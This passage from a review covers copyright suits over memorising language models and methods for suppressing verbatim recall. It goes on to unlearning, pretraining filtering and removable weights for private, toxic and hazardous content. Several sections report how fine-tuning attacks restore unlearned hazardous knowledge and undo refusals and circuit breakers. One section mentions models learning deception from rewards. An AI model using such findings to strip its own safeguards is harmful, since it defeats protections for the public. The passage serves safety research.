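A second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On November 4, a judge dismissed the suit's infringement claims over lyrics but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

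### A duty to limit copying in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out what that policy should contain. Companies that sign the code's copyright chapter promise to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against output that reproduces protected training text in an infringing way, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service.

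The commitment applies whether a company runs the model itself or supplies it to another business. The code sets no maximum rate of extraction and requires no particular method, so a signatory could rely on deduplication, a filter or the goldfish loss. A filter does not help a developer that releases its weights, which is one reason to train protection into an open model such as Apertus.

In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarized one of its articles. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether training a model involves reproducing works, whether the exception for text and data mining covers training, and whether the provider is responsible when a response contains part of a publisher's text. The Court of Justice's interpretations bind national courts, including the one hearing the appeal in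 the GEMA case.

### Ordinary use or the worst case

The relevant rate of copying depends on the legal question. The rate in ordinary use is the better guide to market harm, because a quotation that only an expert can extract is unlikely to reduce an author's sales much. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the OpenAI cases in support of neither side, Sag (2026) argues that judges should also decide whether training was transformative by looking at output under realistic conditions.

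Whether the weights contain a copy depends on what the model can produce, so the worst case is more relevant to that question than the average case. A claim about a particular output doesn't require showing how often the model copies, because one infringing copy is enough, even if it is the only one in a billion conversations.

OpenAI's logs come from people using ChatGPT as OpenAI configured it, so they would not contain the long quotations that fine-tuning can bring back. But if many customers fine-tune models to write fiction, fine-tuning becomes part of ordinary use too.

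### How much effort counts

In the Google case, the court noted that a book costs little compared with the labour of assembling it from snippets. OpenAI similarly argues that no ordinary user would go to as much trouble as the authors' expert, who sent OpenAI's models more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all containing passages from the books. The longest continuous passage the models returned was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.6% of the novel.

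But 5.3 million is the number of prompts in the whole search, not the number needed for one quotation. That is about 25,000 prompts for each of the 212 books. OpenAI says that 0.53% of the attempts produced some copied text, or about one in 190. Someone who already knew which prompt worked would need far fewer attempts, and people share such prompts.

OpenAI's stronger point is that the user had to supply part of the book, and someone who can paste in a page of a novel probably has the novel. This doesn't apply to a model that recites a text when given only its first few words or its title, as ChatGPT did with the German lyrics. Extraction studies would be more useful to courts if they reported how much original text the prompt contained and how many attempts each passage would be expected to take, as well as the total number of prompts.

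### How long a passage must be

Copyright law has no fixed length threshold like the researchers' 50 tokens. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that even an extract of 11 words can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted about 300 words from Gerald Ford's 200,000-word memoir. The memoir was still unpublished, and the magazine had taken the part readers most wanted, Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon.

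Those 300 words were 0.15% of the memoir. By that standard, the 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones* are not negligible just because they are only 0.6% of the book. But Martin's novel is a published bestseller, and OpenAI points out that the passage is in the free sample on Amazon, so ChatGPT reproducing it would do much less harm. If other websites have copied the sample, that may also help explain why the model memorized the passage.

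The length of the original matters too. A 43-word quotation is 0.06% of a 77,000-word novel but more than a fifth of a 200-word song. A filter that ignores anything shorter than 50 tokens could let through a whole chorus, while a 50-token match in a software licence or a list of ingredients may contain nothing that copyright protects. A developer could use a fixed threshold to compare models, but would need shorter limits for poems and lyrics to reduce its legal risk.

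### Whether safeguards help a defendant

In the US fair use cases so far, safeguards have helped. Google limited its snippets, Anthropic filtered Claude's output, and Meta's mitigations helped to keep its models' quotations short. OpenAI now relies on the same argument and gives an unusually detailed account of its own methods:

- **Deduplication.** OpenAI removed repeated text from the training data of GPT-2 by 2019. It added a search for near-duplicates for GPT-3, and later a search for passages that recur in places such as book reviews.
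- **Training.** It avoids repeating an excerpt until the model has gone through the whole dataset. It also uses standard techniques that discourage a model from relying on the peculiarities of single examples.
- **Refusals.** It trains its models to recognize and decline requests for copyrighted text.
- **Filtering.** It checks output against a Bloom filter containing passages that internal tests had found the models likely to recite.

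These are mostly the cheaper methods. The list doesn't include a goldfish loss or any mathematical guarantee, and the filter covers only a subset of the training data. OpenAI concedes that pretraining gives a model no way to distinguish a common idiom from a popular copyrighted passage. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement elsewhere in the brief that the model does not store any particular excerpt of its training data.

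A safeguard can also be used as evidence against its developer. A company that blocks song lyrics evidently knows that its model can produce them, and knowledge is one element of a claim that the company contributed to its users' infringement. In October 2025, Judge Lee allowed such a claim against Anthropic to proceed because the publishers' allegations supported an inference of knowledge (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint*, 2025).

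However, a developer without safeguards would probably face the same inference of knowledge and have a weaker fair use defence. In April 2025, Stein let a similar claim against OpenAI proceed, relying on the publishers' many examples of copied output and on "widely publicized" infringement by users, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). After years of published extraction studies, no large developer could credibly claim to be unaware of the problem.

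## The same methods applied to private, toxic and dangerous content

Besides copyrighted text, a model can learn other things in training that its developer doesn't want it to produce, such as people's phone numbers, abusive language and knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. For each of these, researchers have tried methods related to those in the earlier sections. The results vary a good deal, mostly because these kinds of content differ in what a developer has to recognize and what the model should keep.

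### Copying as a small alignment problem

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The proposal for a copyright tag treats copying as a small but real case of this problem. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Models learn to recite in pretraining, although nobody intends it.
2. Everyone involved wants the behaviour to stop, so the question is purely technical.
3. The behaviour is very hard to specify, because it depends on the wording of a huge number of works and on facts such as when an author died.
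4. Steering a model along a few directions or editing a few weights can't convey that much detail. The protected texts contain more information than the whole model.
5. The developer must therefore supply the detail during pretraining, sentence by sentence, and only tags or something very similar can do this reliably.

The first step is correct, since base models recite before anyone fine-tunes them. The second is too simple, because users often want a famous poem word for word, which is why ParaPO includes a switch that allows quotation. Copying also differs from the failures that worry alignment researchers most. A model that recites is predicting text as its training rewarded, so training that stops recitation might not stop a model from misleading people to reach a goal.

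The fourth step is the weakest because a developer needs all that detail only to suppress protected texts while leaving free ones alone. Suppressing recitation in general takes far less detail. TokenSwap breaks up recitations by changing the probabilities of 110 common words. The curvature edit removed most verbatim recall without a list of texts. It also removed historical quotations, which is consistent with the argument about detail. An output filter avoids the limit by storing the list outside the model. The goldfish loss acts throughout pretraining, as the fifth step requires, but needs no labels.

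Other approaches can therefore work, but a developer who wants a model to quote Keats and not Rowling has to build that distinction into either the training data or a check on the output.

### What a developer has to recognize

| Target | How to recognize it | What the model should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted wording | Compare the output with a finite set of texts | The content |
| Private data | Compare with a list, if one exists | Usually nothing |
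| Dangerous knowledge | Expert judgment and test questions | Harmless knowledge of the same field |
| Toxic language | A reader's or classifier's judgment | The ability to discuss the subject |
| Deception | Compare with the facts and with what the speaker believed | The ability to write about lies |

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) adopt a distinction between "untraining", which removes the influence of particular texts, and "unlearning", which removes a concept or ability regardless of which texts it came from. The word "unlearning" is usually used loosely for both. Dangerous knowledge calls for unlearning in the narrower sense. Neither method suits the problem of verbatim copying, because the developer wants to keep most of what the model learned from the texts.

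Of the three, leaking private data is the most similar to verbatim copying, but private data often consists of short strings, so a goldfish mask has few chances to hide a token. The mask used for Apertus covers one token in 50. If each digit is a token, that mask would leave all ten digits of a phone number in the loss about 82% of the time. Masking one token in four would typically hide two or three digits, and an attacker would then have only 100 to 1,000 numbers to try.

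Masking every digit, as Kosireddy and Lucas did, is safer. Differential privacy, dilution and showing a text early in training also suit private data, because here the aim is to lose the content.

### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

A filter that blocks copied strings would not stop a model from explaining a dangerous procedure in its own words. Removing such knowledge means removing it in every wording, whereas the aim with a licensed book is for the model to keep the knowledge without reproducing the text verbatim.

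The standard test for unlearning hazardous knowledge is the set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Experts wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000. They cover precursors to hazardous knowledge and closely related topics, so that publishing them does little harm. Unlike researchers working on copyright or privacy, Li and colleagues assumed that an unlearning method would not see the material it would be tested on, so it has to generalize from examples to a whole field.

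Their own method changes the model's internal state, h, when it reads text from the forget set. First they compute a direction, v, that stands for ignorance of a topic:

v = h("You are a novice at …") − h("You are an expert at …")

They then fine-tune the model with this loss:

Loss = ‖h_new(x) − (h_old(x) + c × v)‖² + α × ‖h_new(y) − h_old(y)‖²

Here x is hazardous text, y is ordinary text, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the model towards the state of a novice on hazardous text, and the second keeps its state unchanged on ordinary text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 25%.

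| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| After unlearning | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi 34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| After unlearning | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The overall MMLU scores do not show the loss of harmless knowledge closely related to the hazardous material. Zephyr lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep. Ataee and Triantafillou measured similar damage with RMU, a later variant that pushes the model's state on hazardous text towards a random direction instead of a novice's state. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose about ten-thousandfold on hazardous text and a hundredfold on harmless text from the same fields, but did not change on general text.

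Further training can also bring the knowledge back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), it recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method tested. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of several well-known methods stopped Llama 3 8B from relearning the biology material once the attacker tuned the learning rate.

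Newer methods can slow relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested NPO, the unlearning method whose updates shrink once a passage has become unlikely. Accuracy on the biology questions was 26% after unlearning and 63% after fine-tuning on 60 examples. With an added hardening step, accuracy after fine-tuning was only 36%, though 60 examples is a very small attack.

### Filtering dangerous text before training

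Leaving a book out of training is a crude way to prevent copying because the model also doesn't learn the book's content. This isn't a drawback for dangerous knowledge, since the aim is to keep the model from learning it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. The strictest filter deleted every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the final stage, a milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

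Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a score well above the 25% expected from guessing need not reflect any knowledge of biology. The researchers therefore used two stricter subsets, one without questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, and one in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

Filtering reduced the models to chance performance on the second subset, with no visible loss on unrelated tests. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazard-related text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal state when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not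 give the filtered models dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more, and the researchers suspect that good training data would be harder to obtain. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant passage well when they were given it. Circuit breaking made this less effective, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

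Filtering single tokens is closer to the goldfish loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained a classifier to mark medical tokens. In one version, they left those tokens out of the loss but kept them in the input, as the goldfish loss does. In the other, they also replaced those tokens in the input with a blank token.

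The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For whole-document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched an ordinary one. This took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking and 13 times as many after blanking.

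The difference between masking and blanking matters for copying because a model that reads masked words as context seems to learn something about them, even though it never trains to predict them. This is a problem when the aim is to remove medical knowledge, but it helps when the aim is to learn from a novel. It is also consistent with the finding that goldfish models keep much of a text's meaning. The goldfish loss masks only scattered tokens, to interrupt a sentence, whereas Rathi and Radford masked everything the classifier recognized as medical.

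*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) strengthened filtering by adding gradient ascent at intervals throughout pretraining, which pushed the model away from medical knowledge while it learned everything else. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The timing seems to matter a great deal, since gradient ascent on a finished model tends to ruin it.

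Filtering training data also works for protein language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

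Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced, is less sensitive to missed text. The model trains on all the data, but text labelled as dangerous can update only a reserved set of weights, which the developer later deletes. Memorization sinks apply a similar idea to repeated texts.

In a test with a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues labelled only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They deleted the reserved weights, repaired the model with a little general training and then fine-tuned it on two hazardous documents. Its loss on hazardous text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on general text. The increase was nearly as large on hazardous text without the 20 tokens, so the reserved weights had stored more of the subject than the labels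 covered.

Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the reserved weights are good at predicting text about a subject, they also help predict unlabelled text about it, so the other weights have less to learn.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than one million tokens.

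They then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it took to restore that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Reserved weights, then deletion | 92 million |

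Reserving weights slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Both models are tiny, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in models with up to 5 billion parameters. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language each had a removable module, so one training run could serve users with different permissions. Removing a module worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data.

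In an 800-million-parameter version, the researchers labelled only half the data. The filtered model then predicted text from the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training. The model with removable modules did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. The researchers don't yet know whether the separation survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

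Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts of a model is harder once the model has already learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to do this with a trained model. Restricting updates alone left the model's WMDP score at 68.4% after deletion, because the original weights still held that knowledge. The method needed further steps to push it out.

Absorption might help with copies that a developer fails to label, which are the worst weakness of copyright tags. But it may work less well for quotations than for Spanish, which is recognizable from the first word, because the text leading up to a quotation in a book review looks like the rest of the review. Deleting the reserved weights would probably also remove the model's knowledge of the book's content.

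### Toxic language

Filtering works much less well for toxicity. Maini and colleagues rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. After standard safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, but a short round of fine-tuning on mathematics problems then exposed large differences between them. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with after this fine-tuning.

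| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text, reworded to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | About 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worse than the one trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. Toxicity is a tendency that needs no special knowledge, and a model may have to recognize it to avoid it.

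Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. Their token-filtered model had learned little medicine, yet after refusal training with blanks it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many other questions. The unfamiliar subject was enough of a cue for it to refuse, but toxic sentences lack that cue because they mostly use familiar words.

Maini and colleagues inserted the harmfulness tag at random positions in each harmful passage, in an amount equal to 5% of the passage's length. As the model writes, the software follows several continuations at once, checks how likely each is to produce a tag next and drops the half most likely to do so. The proposed copyright tag would appear at sentence breaks and give a signal only there. Placing it at random might let the software steer the model away from a recitation mid-sentence, although a long stretch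 without tags could still lead the model to treat the text as free to copy.

Maini and colleagues also report that adding tags only in fine-tuning left about 30% of harmful requests successful, nearly four times the figure for tags in pretraining. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of early tagging, because the 30% model had ordinary pretraining, while the other's also included the reworded text, refusals and lessons, which had already cut the rate to 20% without tags. O'Brien and colleagues later attacked some of the released models and found that a filtered version did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

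### Which lessons carry over

The finding that carries over best is that it matters when in training a method is applied. Fine-tuning made commercial models reproduce books they had refused to quote, and it restored hazardous biology knowledge after unlearning. Methods applied during pretraining held up better for dangerous knowledge and, with the reservations above, for toxicity. Developers of copying safeguards could also use fine-tuning as a test. Few of them fine-tune a protected model to see whether it copies again, although this test has exposed more weaknesses in unlearning than any prompt.

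Paraphrases help a model learn facts without memorizing their wording, which is useful when the text is a licensed archive but harmful when it contains weapons knowledge. Rewording toxic text helped because it changed the attitude the text expressed.

The comparison with copying is weakest for deception. According to the tagging proposal, labels in pretraining might work even for deceit that models pick up from human writing. But "I ran the tests and they passed" can be honest or a lie depending on the speaker, so a classifier given only the sentence can't label it. Copyright also depends on facts outside the text, but publishers and libraries record most of those facts, while nobody records what speakers believed. A model can also learn to deceive from rewards in later training, where there is no document to tag.
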